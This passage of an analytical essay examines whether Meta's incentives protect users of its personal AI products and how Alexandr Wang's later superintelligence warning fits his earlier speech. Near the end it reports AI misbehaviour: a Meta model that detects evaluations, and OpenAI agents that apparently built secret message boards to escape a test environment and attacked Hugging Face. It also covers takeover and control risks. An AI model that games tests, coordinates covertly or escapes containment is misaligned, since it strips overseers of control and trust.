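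The intimacy Wang describes might make each user of a personal AI worth more to Meta, say 30 instead of 10, but it may also make people less willing to leave. If the share who leave falls from 10% to 5%, the expected loss is 0.3, hardly more than before.

### Advertising and AI chats

Advertising provides nearly all of Meta's revenue, so it is an obvious place to look for a conflict with users. On 1 October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts, Reels and advertisements they see. Someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might get advertisements for hiking boots. Fortune (2025) reported that users could opt out only by not using Meta AI, and the change included conversations held through the Ray-Ban Display glasses.

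Tom's Guide's *Meta will use your AI chats to target ads* lists the UK, the EU and South Korea as exempt from the new policy because of their stricter privacy rules. India is not on the list, so the policy had probably applied to Wang's Indian listeners for two months when he spoke to them about trust.

Meta said it does not show people advertisements based on conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. Chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp do not affect a person's other Meta accounts unless that person has linked them. These are real protections, but sensitive topics are hard to separate from others with the assistant Wang described. A request for a beginner's running plan, for example, could count as either health or a hobby. The promise about sensitive topics also covers only advertisements, and in the announcement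 Meta made no matching promise about posts and Reels.

Meta announced this change and notified its users, so it is poor evidence of hidden misconduct. It is more useful for judging whether people leave once they know. In February, Wang still put the number of people using a Meta app every day at three and a half billion. But most of them come for their friends and families, so the figure doesn't show whether anyone became more careful about what they told the assistant.

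Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, independently confirmed the new wording. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) dates the change in Instagram's privacy policy to 16 December. The revised Facebook policy covers prompts, replies, requested actions and feedback (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*).

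That confirms what Meta told people, but not what its servers do. A user who sees an advertisement for hiking boots can't tell whether it came from a chat, a page they liked or chance. Researchers could test the rule on sensitive topics by opening several hundred new accounts, discussing diabetes with Meta AI on a random half of them, and comparing the advertisements each half receives. No individual user could do this, so detecting violations depends on outsiders with time, money and permission to test.

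### A chat that Meta says it can't read

In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a private mode for Meta AI on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app. According to Ada Derana's *Meta to launch ‘Incognito Chat’ for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026), Meta does not save these conversations, the messages disappear by default, and nobody, including Meta, can see them.

Incognito Chat runs on a system called Private Processing. A phone encrypts each request so that only software in a sealed-off part of a server's processor, called a trusted execution environment, can read it. Before sending the request, the phone obtains an attestation, a hardware-signed statement identifying the software running there. If that software is not an approved version, the phone should block the request.

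Two security firms examined this system before Incognito Chat existed. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers a WhatsApp feature that summarises messages. It explains that the design involves two other companies. Cloudflare keeps a public log of approved software, and Fastly relays requests between users and Meta, which makes it harder for Meta to connect a request with a person.

The other firm, Trail of Bits, spent 12 weeks on its review and found 28 problems, eight of them high severity (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025). One problem was that attestations weren't guaranteed to be fresh, so an attacker might save a valid one and present it again after the software had changed. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Meta dealt with all the problems before it released the feature.

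These reviews are the best outside evidence for any of Meta's AI privacy claims. Meta let specialists look for flaws and let the embarrassing results become public, which is how a company behaves if it expects people to care. But the firms reviewed the foundations in 2025, before Meta built a chat service on them.

Privacy also weakens a safeguard Wang described in his speech. He said Meta could watch overall trends in how people use its AI to spot new risks. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise an AI when even its maker can't see what people asked. If the assistant regularly gave dangerous advice about medicines in Incognito Chat, Meta would have to learn of it from complaints or its own tests.

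### How Muse protects its users

Muse has more to protect than a chat assistant because it can use its owner's email, calendar and bank card. In *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, Constantin (2026) describes the security design as more considered than usual for a launch.

Each user gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the others on the same hardware. It holds the agent and the user's data, so one person's agent can't reach another person's agent or data. A second system, Sentinel, sits between the agent and the internet. It distinguishes permission to read from permission to change things and sets time limits on both. Sentinel lets low-risk tasks go ahead but stops anything consequential until the user approves it.

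Meta says it also hides passwords and card details from the agent, so hidden instructions on a web page can't get the agent to reveal them. Every action leaves a record, so the owner can check what the agent did.

Nearly all of this protects people from criminals, other users and the agent's own mistakes, rather than from Meta, which runs the virtual machines and was the subject of Wang's argument. The record of actions would show that Muse booked a physiotherapist, but not whether Meta had used the booking to work out that the user was injured.

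Meta says that Muse contains no advertising, that the company keeps conversations away from its advertising systems, and that users can refuse to let it train models on their interactions. Constantin notes that the advertising promise is only a policy, which Meta could break without changing the system's design. A confidential version, promised for later in 2026, would change that because Meta could not see inside the workspace.

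| | Use in advertising | Can Meta read it? | What outsiders have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Meta AI chat | Yes, in most regions, apart from sensitive topics | Yes | Open Terms Archive confirmed the wording of the policies |
| Incognito Chat | Impossible if the privacy design works | No, according to Meta | Trail of Bits and NCC Group reviewed the underlying system in 2025 |
| Muse | No, according to Meta | Yes, until the confidential version | Journalists have described the design from Meta's account |

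Users may also struggle to remember which privacy rules apply to which chat. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that people can message Muse inside WhatsApp, which also has ordinary Meta AI and Incognito Chat. Someone could discuss a divorce in all three and get a different level of privacy in each.

### Harm to people who are not customers

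The people who might suffer from a bad personal AI are often not the ones who choose whether to use it, although Wang assumed they were. Naidu points out that the revised Facebook policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, including messages that user sent them. If a woman avoids Meta AI but her brother pastes her messages into it and asks how to reply, she can't punish Meta by leaving, because she already doesn't use the service.

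Glasses make this problem much bigger. The wearer of Meta's glasses benefits from a camera that captures their view, while most of the privacy loss falls on everyone else in the room. A small light comes on during filming, but it warns only people who notice it and know what it means, and 404 Media reported in 2025 that a hobbyist was disabling the light for about $60. A person who sees the light can object to the wearer, but has no dealings with Meta.

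In the formula above, harm to bystanders reduces Meta's profit only if wearers care enough to stop buying glasses. Some will, because they don't want to make their friends uncomfortable. Google Glass failed partly for that reason. But Meta's glasses look almost like ordinary ones, so fewer people will object. Laws on recording and pressure from employers, schools and shops are better suited to protecting bystanders than competition between AI companies.

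### Shutting rivals out of WhatsApp

Wang's argument also depends on people being able to reach Meta's competitors easily. On 15 October 2025, Meta changed the terms under which businesses connect their software to WhatsApp, its most important app in India. According to the law firm TLT, the new terms ban businesses whose main product is an AI chatbot or assistant, but an airline or a shop can still use AI to answer its customers. Existing chatbots had to leave by 15 January 2026. Meta had therefore removed these competitors from WhatsApp five weeks before Wang told his audience that it would "lose out to our competitors".

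Regulators objected before the ban took full effect. The Italian competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built its own assistant into WhatsApp, and in November it widened the case to cover the new terms (AGCM, 2025). On 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend them. Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed" and said chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025).

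In January, after complaints from two chatbot companies, Luzia and Zapia, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, suspended the terms while it investigated. Meta then let chatbots back in but charged for their messages. In April CADE's tribunal ruled that the charge broke CADE's order and upheld a daily fine of 250,000 reais until Meta complied (CADE). Meta argued that the order had never prohibited fees and that its price was reasonable. The fine was roughly $50,000 a day, or about eight seconds of Meta's 2025 revenue, so it gave the company little financial reason to comply quickly.

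The European Union's case followed the same course, with much larger possible penalties. Meta offered paid access in March, and the Commission concluded that the fee was in practice the same as the ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days (European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026)). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual revenue, or about $20 billion based on 2025 figures. It can also charge Meta up to about $27 million for each day of delay.

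These are interim measures, which European regulators use very rarely, and the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029 (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said Meta seemed to be using WhatsApp's reach to favour its own assistant and had given "no convincing justification" for the change.

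Meta replied that the European Commission was letting OpenAI and other giants use a paid product for free, at the expense of European companies that pay for it (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta has a point about OpenAI, which can afford to pay. But small firms such as Luzia also depended on WhatsApp, and half of the complainants were American AI companies, so the case is not simply European protectionism. The Commission's full decision also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals could manage without WhatsApp and that technical strain justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August.

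Anyone with a smartphone can install ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in a minute or two, so the dispute does not show that people lack a choice. But a company confident that its product would win on merit would have had less reason to exclude the alternatives. Convenience also matters a great deal in this market, as the success of the WhatsApp button in India suggests.

The European and Brazilian orders don't apply in India, where a dispute over WhatsApp gives better evidence of how users get protection. In January 2021 WhatsApp announced a new privacy policy that many people took to mean more data sharing with Facebook. Millions downloaded Signal and Telegram, and WhatsApp postponed the change from February to May. Wang could fairly cite this as a case of customers punishing a company, but WhatsApp then went ahead with the policy, and most Indians stayed because the people they wanted to message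 were still there.

The Competition Commission of India later fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees over the policy and ordered WhatsApp to give users more control over data sharing. Meta challenged the order in court. On 23 February 2026, four days after Wang's speech, WhatsApp told the Supreme Court that it would comply (The Hitavada, *Will comply with CCI directions on data sharing, WhatsApp tells SC*, 2026). It promised to do so by 16 March, although the main appeals were still pending, and the new choices had to cover data sharing for advertising (Fox Mandal). Indian users got that choice because of a regulator's order, five years after they first complained.

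### The cost of moving a personal history

A personal assistant should be easier to leave than WhatsApp in one respect, because users don't have to persuade their friends to switch too. But leaving is still hard, because they would lose what the assistant has learned about them.

Users can move some of this easily. If the assistant has stored notes such as "allergic to nuts", the user can ask for a list and paste it into a competitor's product. Connected accounts take a little longer, since the new agent needs new permission to read the calendar and mailbox. Guesses that Meta has drawn from years of Instagram activity are harder to move, and so are half-finished jobs, such as a negotiation with a caterer that is already nine emails long.

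Suppose a user spends five minutes a week correcting and instructing an assistant, which adds up to more than eight and a half hours over two years. If a simple export spares the user 80% of that work when switching, the rest takes about an hour and three quarters, and a fairly small improvement in privacy might justify it. Without an export, the user has to repeat all of the work, and many people who dislike what Meta does will stay anyway.

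European law gives people the right to receive the data they have provided to a company, in a form another company can use, but this right generally does not cover the company's inferences about them. India's 2023 data protection act has no equivalent right. Meta could voluntarily let people export everything Muse has stored about them, including its inferences, in a format other agents can read. That would strengthen Wang's argument more than any promise, because a larger share of unhappy users would leave.

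### Model cards and safety tests

Wang said Meta's incentives were already visible in its conduct, citing its model cards, benchmarks and testing before release. In February 2025, Meta had published its Frontier AI Framework, a policy on the most serious dangers, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would not release a model it classed as high-risk until it had reduced the danger, and would stop developing one it classed as critical. A successor, published with Muse Spark in April 2026, added loss of control over AI to the list of dangers.

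In the technical post introducing Muse Spark, Meta said the model was within safe limits on the serious risks it had tested, and that a fuller safety report would follow. The post also disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deception, had found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Meta investigated and decided the problem was not serious enough to delay the release. Meta deserves credit for publishing the finding, but the finding makes Meta's own favourable test results less convincing.

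Among Meta's competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI usually publish long safety reports on the day they launch a model, so customers can read the results before using it. Google has been less consistent and drew criticism in 2025 for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model card. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D for safety, Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, and Google DeepMind a C. The institute is one of Meta's critics, and its grades predate the Muse models, but they show how Meta's record compared with its competitors' shortly before Wang offered that record as a reason for trust.

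Better documents would still not settle the question Wang raised. A hospital can learn from a model card whether a model is accurate, and a risk framework can make a model less likely to help somebody build a weapon. But outsiders can't learn from either whether Meta uses a conversation about a failing marriage to choose which videos to show the user. To find out, they would have to inspect how data moves between Meta's assistant, feeds and advertising systems.

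### Meta's best replies

Competition is Meta's strongest answer to doubts about its incentives. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are ahead of Meta, so people who dislike its approach can use another good assistant. The companies already compete over whether their assistants carry advertising. In February 2026, the month of the speech, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, while Anthropic promised to keep them out of Claude. Meta's decision to keep advertising out of Muse suggests that it knows users can leave.

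Paid plans also improve Meta's incentives. Muse's cheaper subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. In late 2023, Facebook earned $68 a quarter from each user in the United States and Canada, or about $272 a year at that rate. An American subscriber is therefore worth roughly twice as much to Meta as someone who only sees advertisements, so Meta would lose correspondingly more money by losing that person's trust. People on the free plan, probably including most users in India once Muse arrives there, do not have this extra influence.

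Meta can also argue that its reputation is at stake across all of its apps. If Muse leaked people's medical appointments, some might also close their Instagram accounts. Facebook's history gives reason to doubt how strong this incentive is. In 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's daily users still rose from 1.47 billion in June 2018 to 1.59 billion in June 2019. The large penalty came from the US Federal Trade Commission, which fined the company $5 billion.

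An assistant is easier to abandon than a social network full of friends, so users might react more strongly next time. But their reaction would matter much less if Meta released the confidential version of Muse and let independent specialists examine it, as it did with Private Processing. If the design held up, Meta would be unable to read people's conversations, so it couldn't profit from doing so.

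## How does the speech fit with Wang's later warning about superintelligence?

In Delhi, Wang treated the risks of AI as something a responsible company could manage. Meta would test its models, watch how people used them and answer to its customers, while governance kept pace. Nine months later he doubted that humans could keep control of the most advanced AI.

### The post of 22 November

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Two days later Wang posted an essay on X, "Superintelligence is Arriving". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Wang credited the proof to "an alien mind that we don't understand" and called the atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison.

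Prokerala's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026) reports Wang's view that the hardest questions in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, demand more raw intelligence than the daily work of the most advanced engineers. Models began to do very well on these questions in December 2024, so he thought intelligence stopped being the bottleneck at that point. He expected models to automate AI research, which he considered far easier than solving the Riemann hypothesis. In his view, the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

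The last step is the weakest. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. AI research needs expensive experiments, and running errands requires restaurants and websites to work with the AI. In September, a preview of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 still failed almost half of its tasks in a simulated bank. Such practical problems are most of what separates a model that proves theorems from the assistant Wang described in Delhi, though he could reasonably call them routine engineering.

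He expected models to become "clearly superhuman" at improving themselves and to speed up research in biology, weapons and economics. He found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over "fully unconstrained" self-improvement. He found it equally hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter and more capable than they are in every field.

His requests to the industry were much vaguer. Sunil (2026), in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, quotes him as wanting progress in the "extremely urgent" areas of safety, alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) and security, and wanting companies to think about how to "progress thoughtfully". He also accused the industry of "lazy thinking" for assuming that superintelligence was inevitable and that the only problem was how to build it safely. "We should not be okay with a 'handover'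 of society to AI," he wrote. He believed AI could give everybody more agency, but probably only if the whole industry left its "default path". He didn't say what companies should do instead. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, points out that he also didn't say whether Meta was on the default path.

Faisal (2026), in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*, calls this the first time the head of Meta's superintelligence effort had publicly said that humanity might not stay in control. But Wang had taken the subject seriously before Meta hired him. In March 2025 he published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive. The blogger Zvi explains in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that even the prospect of superintelligence could be highly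 destabilising. "MAIM" stands for "mutual assured AI malfunction", the paper's idea that states will sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. So Wang had probably already considered these fears and left them out of the Delhi speech because he was selling a product there.

The November warning weakens Wang's appeal to Meta's incentives. An AI that automates AI research works inside a laboratory, before customers have a product to reject. If a company lost control of such a system, customers could not restore control by cancelling their subscriptions.

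### How people received it

The post had more than 8 million views in its first half day, according to The Next Web's count, which Lichtenberg cites. Jon Favreau, a former Obama speechwriter, called it madness and wanted elected officials to stop the leading labs from handing control to machines. Conservative podcaster Megyn Kelly asked how many such warnings it would take to get an "all-hands-on-deck reaction". *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) also quotes former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, who said the path of least resistance led to AI taking over many fields and that now was the time to change course.

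Most of the people Giella and Lichtenberg quote are politicians and commentators, who accepted Wang's technical premise and argued about what to do. Rivals said less about it. On the same day, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had landed a vehicle without AI but would be using "a lot of SI", meaning superintelligence, in future. Hindustan Times contrasted Wang's subject with Meta's lagging models in its headline. This is a fair point about Wang's motives, because a company that is behind gains if the leaders slow down, but it doesn't show whether he was right.

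Wang answered Favreau that the path was "not inevitable" and that leadership mattered more than ever. One of his two examples of Meta's restraint was that it had held back Muse for months. Lichtenberg and Faisal take this to mean Muse models, but in September Zuckerberg had said it about the Muse agent, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). The agent is the better example of a delay for safety, because Meta's first new language model was also late, and Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* described it before its release as reportedly worse than its competitors.

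His other example was Zuckerberg's call for labs to use most of their computing power to serve people rather than for recursive self-improvement.

### What recursive self-improvement is

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means that AI repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors with very little human guidance. A model proposes a change to the training method, writes the code, runs the experiment and keeps the change if it works. Its successor then does the same work better. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that the industry had not fully reached this point, since people still chose the research goals.

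Part of the danger is speed. Suppose people take twelve months to build the first generation of a model, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. Five generations would take just over 23 months, and the last would take about three weeks. Nobody could examine a system thoroughly before its successor arrived. If training and testing always took at least three months, five generations would take only slightly longer, 27 months, and people would have three months to study each of the last three.

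Wang's words "fully unconstrained" matter because he did not say that control would be impossible if a lab required human approval for each generation, limited the computing power involved, or stopped when a test went badly. Researchers at Meta had already proposed a similar approach, "co-improvement", in which people and AI do the research together. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 437*, wondered whether they were "just grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist". The doubt is reasonable, because if people become the slowest part of the process, a company racing its competitors will be tempted to leave them out.

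### Does Wang or Meta want a ban?

Wang did not call for a ban on superintelligence in either the speech or the later warning, but politicians used his warning post as evidence for stricter limits on AI. Within hours, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona shared the post and urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Cory Booker wanted Congress to "rein in the race to recursive self-improvement" but did not explicitly call for a ban.

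Ansari co-sponsors a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Faisal reports that it would freeze work on models built with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new government department had written safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model passed that threshold in 2024, so the freeze would affect Wang's division. Outside Congress, the Future of Life Institute called in September for pressure on companies to limit their use of RSI immediately (Brakel 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*).

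Meta's actual position is much weaker. In the August essay on Meta's website, Zuckerberg wanted to allocate enough computing power to RSI "to remain competitive" and commit the "significant majority" to people's own goals. In November, Wang said "the vast majority". Neither man gave a percentage, though a majority could mean 55% or 95%, and neither offered a way for outsiders to check it. If Meta used a tenth of its computing power for RSI, that would correspond to about $14 billion of its planned 2026 capital spending.

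Zuckerberg has also rejected the kind of joint action that Wang's post seems to require. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown, and Altman and Musk supported the idea. Zuckerberg replied that every lab already had "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace. A month earlier he had written that any lab that didn't let its AI use a lot of computing power to improve itself would "inherently fall behind". If the earlier claim is right, each lab has an incentive to go faster than it thinks safe, and an agreement would help.

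Not all of Meta's staff share Zuckerberg's view. In July, Dawn Song, its vice president of AI research, joined more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies in asking the US government for a framework to slow AI development, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. Wang's call for the "whole industry" to change course was closer to Song's position than to Zuckerberg's.

### Safety through a balance of power

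Zuckerberg's essay takes a different approach to safety. He wants many people and businesses to have agents that pursue different goals, compete and hold one another in check, so that safety doesn't depend on one benevolent superintelligence. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a lab to train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, justice would be fairer than it is now. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity, where a single superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but widespread access would help everyone repair their systems.

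This idea has support outside Meta. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), wants to open up self-improvement and "democratize it as much as possible", to avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Concentrated control of superintelligence would be frightening even if the AI obeyed its owners perfectly, and plans that rely on one careful lab do little to prevent such concentration.

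But the AI lawyers would be equal only if their clients could afford the same amount of computing power. Daly objects that Zuckerberg's planned auction of extra capacity would not direct resources to what people collectively value most. A landlord with forty properties could outbid a tenant, whose free lawyer would then have less computing time.

Self-improvement creates a bigger problem, which Zuckerberg raises himself. He says an AI working on its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. Let s be the share of the world's computing power that such an AI uses, and k its gain in efficiency. Its share of all effective computing power is then

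sk / (sk + 1 − s)

With 10% of the hardware and a gain of 100, it would have about 92% of the effective total. With 1% of the hardware, it would have about half. So under his own assumptions, a promise to give people the "significant majority" of computing power would not preserve the balance.

A lab could answer by passing every improvement on to its users' agents. If the agents gained the same factor of 100, the self-improving system's share would fall back to 10%. But the lab would have to do this almost immediately, and people would then depend on agents whose design they had not chosen and might not understand. Zuckerberg's other answer is that several labs might reach RSI at about the same time and check one another. He concedes that nobody can count on those systems being benevolent.

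### Is a personal AI the alternative to a handover?

The speech and the warning can fit together if "handover" means that a few companies or their machines make society's decisions. The assistant Wang described in Delhi does what its user asks. In November he wanted "all humans" to have "greater agency and empowerment". If billions of people each direct an AI, they keep the power that a central system would take from them.

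An AI far more capable than its user may end up directing the user. Suppose an agent looks through 200 venues for the Delhi event and shows its user three. The user makes the final choice, but the agent has already rejected 197 options for reasons the user never sees. This is harmless when the choice is a venue, but if the agent also chooses which treatments, jobs and political arguments its user hears about, the user could approve every decision and still have very little influence over their own life. This could happen to billions of people even if their agents never lie and have no hostile goals.

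Zuckerberg replies that people will not adopt agents they don't trust, so by the time billions use and scrutinise them, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This argument has the same weakness as Wang's appeal to incentives, because users can't easily tell whether an adviser more capable than they are has slowly changed what they want. An AI's popularity is poor evidence of alignment, since a very persuasive AI would be popular too.

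A better reply is that people can often judge work they could not have done. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a patient can get a second opinion. Users could have one company's agent check the advice of another's. Checking works best where there is a clear standard, as in mathematics or accounting, and worst for goals like being a better friend.

It also requires the agents to check each other honestly. Platformer reports that OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate their escape from a test environment, and rebuilt them after the company deleted the first ones. Those agents all came from one lab, and agents with different makers and users may be less likely to cooperate. But most people using Meta's AI would have agents built on the same few models, so millions of agents could easily share the same fault.

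Spreading superintelligence widely does not resolve Wang's doubt either. If people cannot control one AI that is 1,000 times more capable than they are, giving everyone such an AI leaves each person with the same problem. Competition among the AIs might stop any one from taking over, but it would not put people in charge.

Wang has an easier way to reconcile his two positions, although he hasn't taken it. His Delhi examples don't clearly need superhuman intelligence, so Meta could build a reliable agent for them while staying far short of the system he fears. But Meta would then have to give up Zuckerberg's larger promises, such as an AI that invents a cure for a relative's disease.

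### Who else gets the tool, and who owns it

Wide access also helps people who want to do harm. If one person in ten million wanted to start an epidemic, a billion users would include 100 such people. In the Platformer column, Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, compares Zuckerberg's plan to giving everyone a dragon "in the name of safety".

Zuckerberg answers that defenders will have more computing power than criminals and sometimes better models. He also wants labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models so it can repair critical systems before the models are released. This is a good answer for cybersecurity, because a software company can use AI to search its own code and send fixes to millions of machines within hours. Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, which used open models to fix its weaknesses after an attack. Newton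 draws the opposite lesson from the same incident, because the attacker was an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be isolated.

Biology is harder, since a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Zuckerberg would restrict dangerous materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and adjust the approach if "harmful examples" appeared. Controls on materials could stop many attackers who had only instructions. But Newton objects that the essay doesn't explain how to handle a harm that nobody can learn from gradually, such as an engineered pandemic. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that rapid AI progress would leave no time for "slow trial and error".

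Meta has already restricted access for this reason. According to Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang*, Wang told Bloomberg that Muse Spark "triggered some high risk areas" early in its training, particularly biological ones, and that the company therefore kept the weights closed. That was sensible, because a company can monitor and block requests on its own servers, but people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

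But closed weights leave the power with Meta. Goodman (2026) argues in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that agents running on a few companies' computers cannot empower people, because those companies decide who gets how much capacity. She notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. Meta would be a fifth owner, which would improve the balance among companies far more than the balance between companies and individuals.

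Zuckerberg offers private modes and open models as limits on Meta's power. He also says the company's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This does limit his power as chief executive, but he controls Meta's shareholder votes and therefore who sits on the board. The directors' oversight also covers only releases, and the self-improvement that worries Wang could happen before any release.

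Goodman would use public rules instead. She suggests requiring the owners of computing power to serve customers without discrimination, setting some capacity aside for public use, and making companies disclose how much they control and how much they keep for themselves. Disclosure would be particularly useful to Wang, because outsiders could see whether Meta was using the "vast majority" of its computers to serve people.
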